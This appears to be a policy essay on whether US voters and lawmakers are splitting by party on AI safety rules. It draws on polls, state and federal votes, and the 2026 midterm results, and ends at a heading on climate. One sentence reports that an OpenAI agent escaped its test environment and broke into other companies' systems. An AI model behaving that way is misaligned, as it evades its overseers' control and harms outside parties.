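Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that uses existing methods. All participants would read the same short description of a rule, such as one requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government. The groups would differ only in what they learned about the rule's supporters.

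| Group | What people read besides the rule |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The head of a leading AI company supports it |
| 3 | The same, and the executive is a major Republican donor |
| 4 | The same, and the executive is a major Democratic donor |
| 5 | Republican leaders in Congress support it |
| 6 | Democratic leaders in Congress support it |

The main outcome would be support for the rule. The same people would also say whether a new majority should repeal it, what they think of the executive, and whether they would use the company's products. The researchers should also ask which party people think favors the rule, to check whether they connect it with the donor's party.

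Using an invented executive would keep people's existing opinions of Altman or Amodei from affecting the results, but researchers would have to deceive participants and tell them the truth afterward. They could run part of the test without deception by using Musk, who endorsed SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, a few weeks after endorsing Trump. Researchers could tell all participants about the SB 1047 endorsement and only half of them about the Trump endorsement. The drawback is that most people already know Musk's politics.

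The most important comparison is between groups 3 and 4. The researchers would subtract the partisan gap in one from the gap in the other. If *n* people from each party are in each group and support is near 50 percent, the standard error of this difference is about 1/√*n*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need *n* = (2.8/*d*)². For a difference of 10 points (*d* = 0.1), that is 784 people per party in each group, or about 9,400 in all. For 5 points, it is 3,136, or about 37,600 in all. Asking people about the rule some weeks before the experiment would cut these numbers by about half if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7.

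Cohen could detect effects with only 72 students because the effects were very large. An executive's effect is likely to be smaller than a party's, so a small study that found no effect would be weak evidence that none exists.

If the gap changed as much between groups 3 and 4 as between groups 5 and 6, an executive's politics would be working as a party cue. If only the politicians changed the gap, donations would matter to voters mainly when party leaders took up the rule themselves. If support fell in both parties as soon as people read that a company head favored the rule, before any mention of donations, that would point to suspicion of regulatory capture rather than partisanship.

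Even a clear effect would need to be scaled down for the electorate, because every participant in the experiment is told about the donor, while few people find out in ordinary life. If the news widened the gap by 10 points among those who heard it, but only one voter in five heard it, the gap among all voters would widen by about 2 points.

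## Have Republican and Democratic voters split on AI rules?

Opinion polls can't isolate an executive's influence the way such an experiment could, but they can show whether the parties' voters have moved apart. Voters have moved far apart on how well the government is handling AI, but on particular safety rules the polls mostly find gaps of 12 points or less, with majorities of both parties in favor. Both results can come from the same people in the same week, so readers need to know which question was asked to interpret a headline about a partisan divide on AI.

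### How the parties changed places

The longest series of polls comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were more worried at first. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent.

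The national figures don't show this because they barely changed. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

Pew has also asked people how confident they are in the government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop it responsibly. It asked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, when Donald Trump was. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports the later survey, which covered 5,119 adults. In the table below, a minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

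| Answer | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

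All three gaps moved in the same direction, but the gap on government moved 29 points, about twice as far as either of the others. Democrats seem to have become warier of AI in general than Republicans have, and the change of president probably explains much of the extra movement on government. The periods don't match exactly, so this breakdown is rough.

Opinion of the government also changed quickly. In late March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans did, against 36 percent of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, so Democrats were more likely to trust a foreign regulator than their own. Respondents had very little time to judge the new administration's work on AI, so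 most were probably judging who was in charge.

Pew's question about companies is the most relevant to executives' politics. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers in 2024, but by early 2026, after several company heads had courted Trump, Democrats were clearly more distrustful than Republicans. That fits the widening reputation gaps in the Harris poll. But Pew asked about US companies as a whole, so its figures can't separate the influence of any executive from the influence of Trump's support for the industry.

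### One survey, two very different gaps

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, between February 17 and March 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points for the full sample. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent thought it had done about the right amount, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. "Too little" was the answer of 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. The partisan gap was 24 points, but a small majority of Republicans wanted more regulation while their party held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

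The center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, with 22 percent in each party, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

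The center's researchers concluded that AI was less polarized than other issues. It was less polarized than immigration, but the 65-point gap is still very large, nearly three times the gap on whether the government had done too little. When a question names Harris and Trump, people may answer by saying whom they voted for.

### Gaps by type of question

Several other polls allow a wider comparison:

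- *Trump and AI* (2026) gives results for 1,007 likely voters polled online on September 15 and 16. The results sheet names no pollster, so its figures deserve some caution.
- The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, polled likely voters in June 2026. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* and Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, report the results.
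- Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, in May 2026. The results are in Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.
- The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, as described in Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
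- Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters in early October 2026. The party figures appear in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).
- The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 adults the same month, according to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

| Subject | What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
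| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | Likely voters, September 2026 | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| | Harris would have handled AI regulation better | Pennsylvania, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| The government | Has done too little to regulate AI | Pennsylvania, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| | Should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
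| | Is doing too little to regulate AI | USC, October 2026 | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Priorities | Safety matters more than innovation | Likely voters, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| | Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| A specific rule | Formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | AIPI, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| | Guaranteed off switch | AIPI, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
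| | Mandatory safety tests before release | AIPI, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| | Government test before decision-making AI goes into use | Maryland, July–August 2025 | 81% | 84% | −3 |

Across pollsters with different methods and sympathies, the size of the partisan gap depends on what the question mentions. Answers to questions about Trump mostly reflect what people think of him. In the September poll of likely voters, 95 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans disapproved of his performance as president, a gap of 72 points. The gap on his AI policy was 68 points. Questions about "the government" produce gaps of around 20 points, and questions that describe a rule produce much smaller ones.

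Among the specific rules, only the release review shows a clear gap between the parties. If about 350 of AIPI's 1,007 voters belonged to each party, the margin of error on a gap would be roughly 7 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance and a 12-point gap probably isn't. The review question also puts the government in charge, which may have put off some Republicans. But Trump had signed an order eight days earlier asking developers to submit models voluntarily for a federal security review, so some Republicans may have thought they were endorsing his idea.

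Some AI policies divide voters. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The gap was around 20 points, even though the question didn't mention Trump. The parties already disagreed about international cooperation, and voters seem to have applied those views to AI. A testing rule that depended on a treaty could therefore be more divisive than the same rule in a domestic law.

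### Local officials divided earlier

A survey of politicians found almost the opposite pattern. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, such as more surveillance and misinformation, but Democrats were more favorable to a wide range of policies, including regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

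Officials may see a new AI rule as another case of government regulating business, which they already have a position on, while many voters consider only whether the rule sounds sensible. If so, polls of voters will understate how much lawmakers disagree.

The survey also found that the gap between the parties' officials halved as AI was becoming a prominent issue. In 2022, 75 percent of Democratic officials and 43 percent of Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI, a gap of 32 points. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the shares were 84 and 68 percent, a gap of 16 points. This counts against the view that attention alone drives the parties apart. The gap also predates the recent donations.

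### What a change of president would alter

The Maryland researchers had asked about the same rules in March 2024, under Biden. Support for a government test of decision-making AI was 81 percent then and 79 percent in 2025. Support for audits rose from 77 to 78 percent, and support for making companies disclose how they trained their systems rose from 72 to 74 percent. Over roughly the same period, the gap between the parties in confidence in the government, as measured by Pew, swung by 29 points. The 2025 survey began just after the White House published a plan opposing AI regulation, and 84 percent of Republicans still favored the test.

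The two sets of figures suggest that a new president changes whom voters trust to regulate AI much more than which rules they want, although the evidence covers only one change of president and the Maryland rules are not about frontier models. If a Democrat took office in January 2029, Republicans would probably lose confidence in federal AI regulation again and Democrats would regain it. Some Republicans who now think the government does too little might decide that it does too much, without changing their minds about testing.

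So the danger to a safety rule depends on which party is in power. If Republicans were in opposition and wanted to repeal a testing law, few of their voters would be asking for repeal, but the party could win many of them over by attacking the agency that runs the tests. Under a Republican president, the greater danger may be that officials quietly stop enforcing the law. Republican voters are more inclined to trust their own side's regulators, so they may not notice or mind, and Democrats who do mind would have little influence over those officials.

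### Trump's stand in September 2026

Trump's attacks on AI "doomers" in September 2026 gave Republican voters an unusually clear signal of where their party stood. Polls from around that time suggest this may have changed how they see AI.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that on September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A week later, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. In a YouGov poll at the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans had said that AI was advancing too quickly.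 The partisan gap on this question appears to have grown from 5 points to about 25 in four months.

Different pollsters asked the two questions in slightly different words, so some of the growth in the gap between the parties may come from those differences. But the national figure for "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls, at 63 percent in Pew's February survey and 64 percent in AP-NORC's. If people's views were sorting by party, you would expect a steady total and a wider gap. Neither question mentions the government or a rule, so a wide gap doesn't always come from attitudes toward whoever holds office.

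Polls show no matching fall in Republican support for regulation. In the Pennsylvania survey in February and March, 53 percent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little, compared with 68 percent in the USC survey in October, after Trump's attacks. Those surveys also used different samples, and a 15-point difference is too large to take at face value. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* offers a steadier comparison from a single pollster. The share of likely voters who said the government needed to regulate AI was 61 percent in March and 64 percent in mid-September.

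A likely explanation is that Trump had told his supporters not to slow AI down, and many think AI needs rules but shouldn't slow down. A Politico poll that month found that 63 percent of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but opinion was split on slowing down if that meant falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

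### Perceived risk and ideology

Beliefs about AI's danger seem to drive support for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Neither left–right ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference.

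Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either other feature, and it didn't vary with participants' ideology.

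These results favor the view that AI cuts across the parties, but the finding on ideology pools seven countries, and the average could hide a partisan split in the United States. For example, the same study found that Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international regulation, which agrees with the 51 to 49 percent split in the Fox News poll. But in that poll, Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions.

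Within the United States, people who see AI as riskier do tend to want more government action. In the Pennsylvania survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. A party leader who persuades supporters that the dangers are exaggerated could therefore weaken their support for a rule without mentioning it. So YouGov's 24-point gap on whether the risks are very serious is a worse sign for safety rules than the 68-point gap on Trump's AI policy.

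### How firmly people hold these views

Pollsters can easily get large majorities for safety rules, because few people will reject a safety test when the question doesn't mention a drawback. AIPI also has an interest in finding support for testing. But Fox News, which had no such interest, found similar majorities for protecting the public first, so advocacy alone can't explain the results.

The Maryland survey deals with the problem best. Participants read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, and experts from both sides checked the material. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, and nearly four in five supported the test in the end. But the participants came from panels of people who sign up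 to take surveys, and they did not learn which party or company was behind each argument, though they would in a real campaign.

Voters can also agree with both sides. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports further results from the Institute for Family Studies survey. The institute opposes preemption but says it tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored AI companies. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make those companies liable for harm to children, and 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate AI. But when the institute showed people a statement by David Sacks, without naming him, about clearing away red tape to help American companies win, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed.

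Voters agree even less on who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42 to 40 percent. In a Rasmussen poll the same month, Democrats had a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better.

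Few people base their vote on AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the November election what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1 percent. This is compatible with the NBC exit poll, in which most voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor, because someone can call AI a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main one. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills gives no breakdown by party, so the October surveys remain the latest measure of the partisan gap.

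Party cues can most easily change views that people hold loosely, and many Republicans are still undecided. In the September poll of likely voters, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. Trump has also sent mixed signals on testing. He attacked calls for a slowdown, but in June he asked developers to submit models for voluntary review, and in the autumn he announced that several had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. Republican voters have not yet had to choose between a mandatory testing rule and a president who campaigns against it.

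## Have lawmakers split on AI rules?

Most Republican voters still favor particular safety rules, but lawmakers pass and repeal those rules, and they can split even when their voters agree. The partisan gaps below are calculated from all of each party's members, including those who didn't vote. The gap on AI votes has ranged from 2 points to nearly 100, so how divided lawmakers appear depends heavily on which vote is cited.

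### What the 99–1 vote measured

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. About 98 percent of House Republicans voted for the bill and no Democrat did. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with every Democrat and 52 of the 53 Republicans voting for removal.

Republicans hadn't changed their minds that fast. House members were voting on Trump's main bill, which covered taxes and spending, and few Republicans would have rejected it over one provision on AI. Senators voted on the moratorium by itself, but only once it was clearly going to lose. The night before, the Republican Marsha Blackburn had abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium too.

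The 99-to-1 vote shows that a majority of senators wanted the moratorium gone, but not how large that majority was. The count would have been the same if 55 senators objected to the moratorium and another 44 didn't want to be on the losing side. Those who objected had different reasons. A senator who wanted strict testing of frontier models and one who wanted states to protect musicians from AI imitations could both vote to remove it. Cruz himself still wanted federal law to override state AI laws more than a year later.

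### State votes

California's SB 53 also began with a lopsided vote, passing the state Senate 37–0 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven of the ten Republicans voted for it. But the bill then dealt with a public computing project and whistleblower protections, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still lists as its subjects. Amendments over the summer added the main requirements, that large developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

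Opposition appeared once the bill contained those duties. In September the Assembly passed it 59–7 and the Senate approved the new text 29–8. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members as voting yes, of whom 55 were Democrats and four were Republicans. The Assembly had 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans, so 92% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans voted yes, a gap of 72 points.

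| Vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US House, May 2025, budget bill including the moratorium | 0% | 98% | −98 |
| US Senate, July 2025, removing the moratorium | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| California Assembly, September 2025, final SB 53 | 92% | 20% | 72 |

The 59–7 total doesn't show most of this gap, because 14 Assembly members didn't vote. California bills need a majority of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no and lets a member avoid going on record against a popular bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the result bipartisan. That is accurate, since four Republicans voted for the bill, but four-fifths of the party's Assembly members did not.

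Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Elon Musk endorsed, offers a rough check on whether an executive's support moves lawmakers. In August 2024, Assembly Republican Devon Mathis argued that it was time for Big Tech to play "by some kind of a rule," as ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported. The Senate then passed SB 1047 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A year later SB 53, which Anthropic supported, got 29 votes to 8. The results were almost the same, even though a Trump donor endorsed the first bill and a company that Trump's advisers disliked supported the second. But the bills differed in other ways, and California had too few Republicans to stop either one.

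The California example may make the divide look larger than it is. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, passed in 2025 with votes from both parties. But Democratic governors signed the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so politicians can easily treat such laws as Democratic policy regardless of how individual legislators voted.

In Utah the dispute was among Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a 2026 bill to require frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and the White House opposed it. The bill had no prominent Democratic sponsor, so the administration's objection is hard to explain as a reaction to Democrats. It fits the administration's general opposition to state AI laws.

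### Federal bills and one objection

Congress had strong reasons to act on AI in 2026. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings revived several bipartisan proposals and prompted new efforts within a week.

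| Measure | Leading Democrats | Leading Republicans | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley | A program in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI |
| Frontier Act | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | A comprehensive federal framework |
| Kill switch bill | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | A way for a person to shut an AI system down |
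| Draft from Senate negotiations | Amy Klobuchar | Ted Cruz | A duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption of state laws |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Mark Warner, Brian Schatz | None | Mandatory standards and early government access to models |

Stan (2026) describes the terms of the Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Republicans also proposed rules. In September, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, another kill switch bill, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

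Bipartisan sponsorship can overstate agreement as badly as a lopsided vote does. People call a bill bipartisan if it has one sponsor from each party, but it usually needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Hawley called his bill with Blumenthal "pretty modest," according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and it still hadn't received a floor vote. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill under negotiation between Cruz and Klobuchar should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said a committee could take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

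Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the last bill in the table by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

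Cruz said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without both sides. None of these reasons concerned a company or its politics.

A partisan wish to punish Anthropic's cause explains this objection poorly. The draft from Cruz's own negotiations would let the government block unsafe models, a power at least as strong as any in Warner's bill. The two sides disagreed over who should hold the power and whether states could keep their own rules, and both disputes are older than any AI executive's donations. But a senator who wanted to please Trump might give the same reasons, and we can't infer from one senator's objection how the other 52 Republicans would have voted.

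While Warner was making his request, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were having lunch with a group of company heads that included Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei. Johnson afterward praised the industry's statement of principles but did not promise to write a law. Although the executives backed different sides in the elections, together they had given Republican leaders an alternative to legislation.

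Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner would try again but expected Congress to be away until after the election. Some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Republicans had little to lose by refusing, and the request gave Democrats a clear contrast to campaign on.

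### Republicans against the White House

Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" in mid-September, and Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. They and Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible for technology, held most of the power to decide whether a safety bill got a vote. A party can look more united against a rule than its members are, because members who would support the rule never get to vote on it.

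Hawley has broken most clearly with that position. In a Washington Post op-ed on the day of Cruz's objection, he cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before release. Ron DeSantis proposed his own AI rules for Florida in late 2025 and defended states' right to regulate. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, took a middle position, telling reporters that the industry could help work out self-imposed rules and some form of certification.

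These Republicans may not reliably support the same safety rules. Hawley wants the federal government to test models, while DeSantis mainly wants it to leave states alone. A federal testing law that overrode state laws could satisfy Hawley but lose DeSantis's support.

Republicans' position may also partly reflect their control of the White House. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see how parties talk about AI and work. Parties on the right mostly promoted adoption, and the radical left most clearly favored restriction. After controlling for ideology, governing parties were still more likely to promote AI, and opposition parties leaned more toward regulating it.

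If American parties behave the same way on safety, Democrats might become less keen on regulation after winning the presidency, and Republicans keener after losing it. Joe Biden's 2023 order is a counterexample, because a governing party imposed it. The speeches were also about jobs, which divide left and right in more familiar ways than tests for dangerous AI abilities do.

### The November 2026 elections

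Democrats took both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Senate seats they won from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future, the industry's network, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina and the House races of Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its winning candidates were all in safe seats except Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat. Its rival, Public First, backed four Democrats who won and five Republicans, of whom only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

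The two populist groups opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. The groups had 11 targets between them because both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party.

Counting each person once, Gage names 24 general-election candidates whom these groups or Alliance for a Better Future, another pro-industry group, supported or opposed.

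| Candidates | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 5 | 1 |
| Republicans | 1 | 17 |

If the national swing decided these races, Democrats would have won and Republicans would have lost, which is what happened for 22 of the 24 candidates. A rival explanation, that voters favored the safety groups' candidates and rejected those the industry supported or the populists opposed, fits 19. The two explanations predict the same result for 17 candidates, so only the other seven help show which is better.

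The swing correctly predicts five of those seven results, which are the defeats of four Republicans whom Public First backed and the victory of Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future backed. Moskowitz beat Scott Singer, one of the four, so in that district the industry's Democrat defeated the safety network's Republican. The rival explanation correctly predicts the other two results. Ricketts was running in a strongly Republican state, and a Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

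This count doesn't prove the money had no effect, because it leaves out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats and because groups often attack politicians who are already in trouble. A better test would compare districts with similar voting histories. If Republicans lost 8 points in districts without AI ads and 9 points in similar districts with them, the ads might account for the 1-point difference, which is enough to decide only a very close race.

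Even if the ads changed few votes, lawmakers who believe they worked may now hesitate to vote for a large bill that contains an AI moratorium. In the last days of the campaign, Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for the May 2025 vote on the budget bill, and all four lost. In polls the group paid for, voters in those districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable, Curi reported.

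### How a cause can lose its allies

Elections can make support for AI safety rules more partisan even if no voter or lawmaker changes their mind about AI. If a rule has supporters in both parties and its Republican supporters lose their seats for unrelated reasons, most of its remaining supporters will be Democrats. Republicans who work with Democrats often represent closely divided districts, and those are the seats a party loses first in a bad election year.

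In a hypothetical House, 80 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans support a bill requiring safety tests. Republicans then lose 40 seats to Democrats, 32 of whom (the same 80 percent) support the bill. The change in total support depends on how many of the 40 defeated Republicans supported it.

| | Before the election | After, if 25 of the 40 supported the bill | After, if 5 of the 40 did |
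| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats in support | 172 of 215 (80%) | 204 of 255 (80%) | 204 of 255 (80%) |
| Republicans in support | 55 of 220 (25%) | 30 of 180 (17%) | 50 of 180 (28%) |
| Total support | 227 | 234 | 254 |
| Gap in points | 55 | 63 | 52 |

In the middle column, the bill gains seven votes, but Republicans fall from about a quarter of its supporters to an eighth. The bill would be easier to pass in the new House and probably easier to repeal after Republicans won the seats back. In the last column, most of the defeated Republicans opposed the bill, and the partisan gap narrows.

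The 2026 results include some of each. The defeats of Public First's four Republicans fit the middle column, but none was a sitting member of Congress, so their defeats removed possible future supporters of safety rules rather than existing votes. In the Senate, Hawley and Kennedy weren't up for election and remain in office. Tillis, who had voted to keep the moratorium, did not run, and a Democrat won the seat. All four House Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked had voted for the bill containing the moratorium, but so had nearly every other House Republican.

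The more lasting damage could be that Republicans become harder to recruit as supporters of safety rules. Public First promised to help Republicans who supported such rules, but four of the five it backed lost. A Republican choosing a position for 2028 may see little reward in supporting the rules, or may decide that nothing could have saved those candidates in 2026.

### What politicians did with the result

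In their victory speeches, several winning Democrats presented AI regulation as their party's cause. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects passages on technology from these speeches. Warner told supporters that AI was too important to leave to "Donald Trump and a few of these tech bros making all the rules." Illinois governor JB Pritzker boasted of "the toughest AI regulations in the country," and New York governor Kathy Hochul of holding the most powerful AI companies accountable. Such speeches are clear party cues. But many of the other passages were about data centers or Musk, and Hendrix selected speeches that mentioned technology, so the collection can't show how prominent AI safety was on election night.

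Some Republicans drew the opposite lesson to Warner's. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued two days after the election that the party had lost ground on AI safety. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urged Republicans to write the president's September accord with AI companies into law so that they could win the issue by 2028. On November 11, Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to endorse a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to Mathis (2026) in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. The moratorium would stop construction without setting safety rules for models.

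Spicer's argument matters more than an op-ed normally would because Democrats can't pass a federal safety law alone. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Cruz and Johnson will lose that power. But with 54 Senate seats, they would still need six Republicans to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 13 Republican senators and, with an estimated 255 House seats, about 35 House Republicans to override him. Before the election, Lieu privately proposed that a Democratic House create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reported. A law written there with Republican votes would be harder for a later Republican majority to dismiss as the other party's work.

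## How climate, vaccine and online platform rules became partisan

Climate, vaccine and online platform rules all began with support from both parties or little attention from either, and all later became partisan to some degree. Their histories are long enough to show when the parties' voters moved apart, who moved first, what role business leaders played and what happened to the rules.

### Climate change

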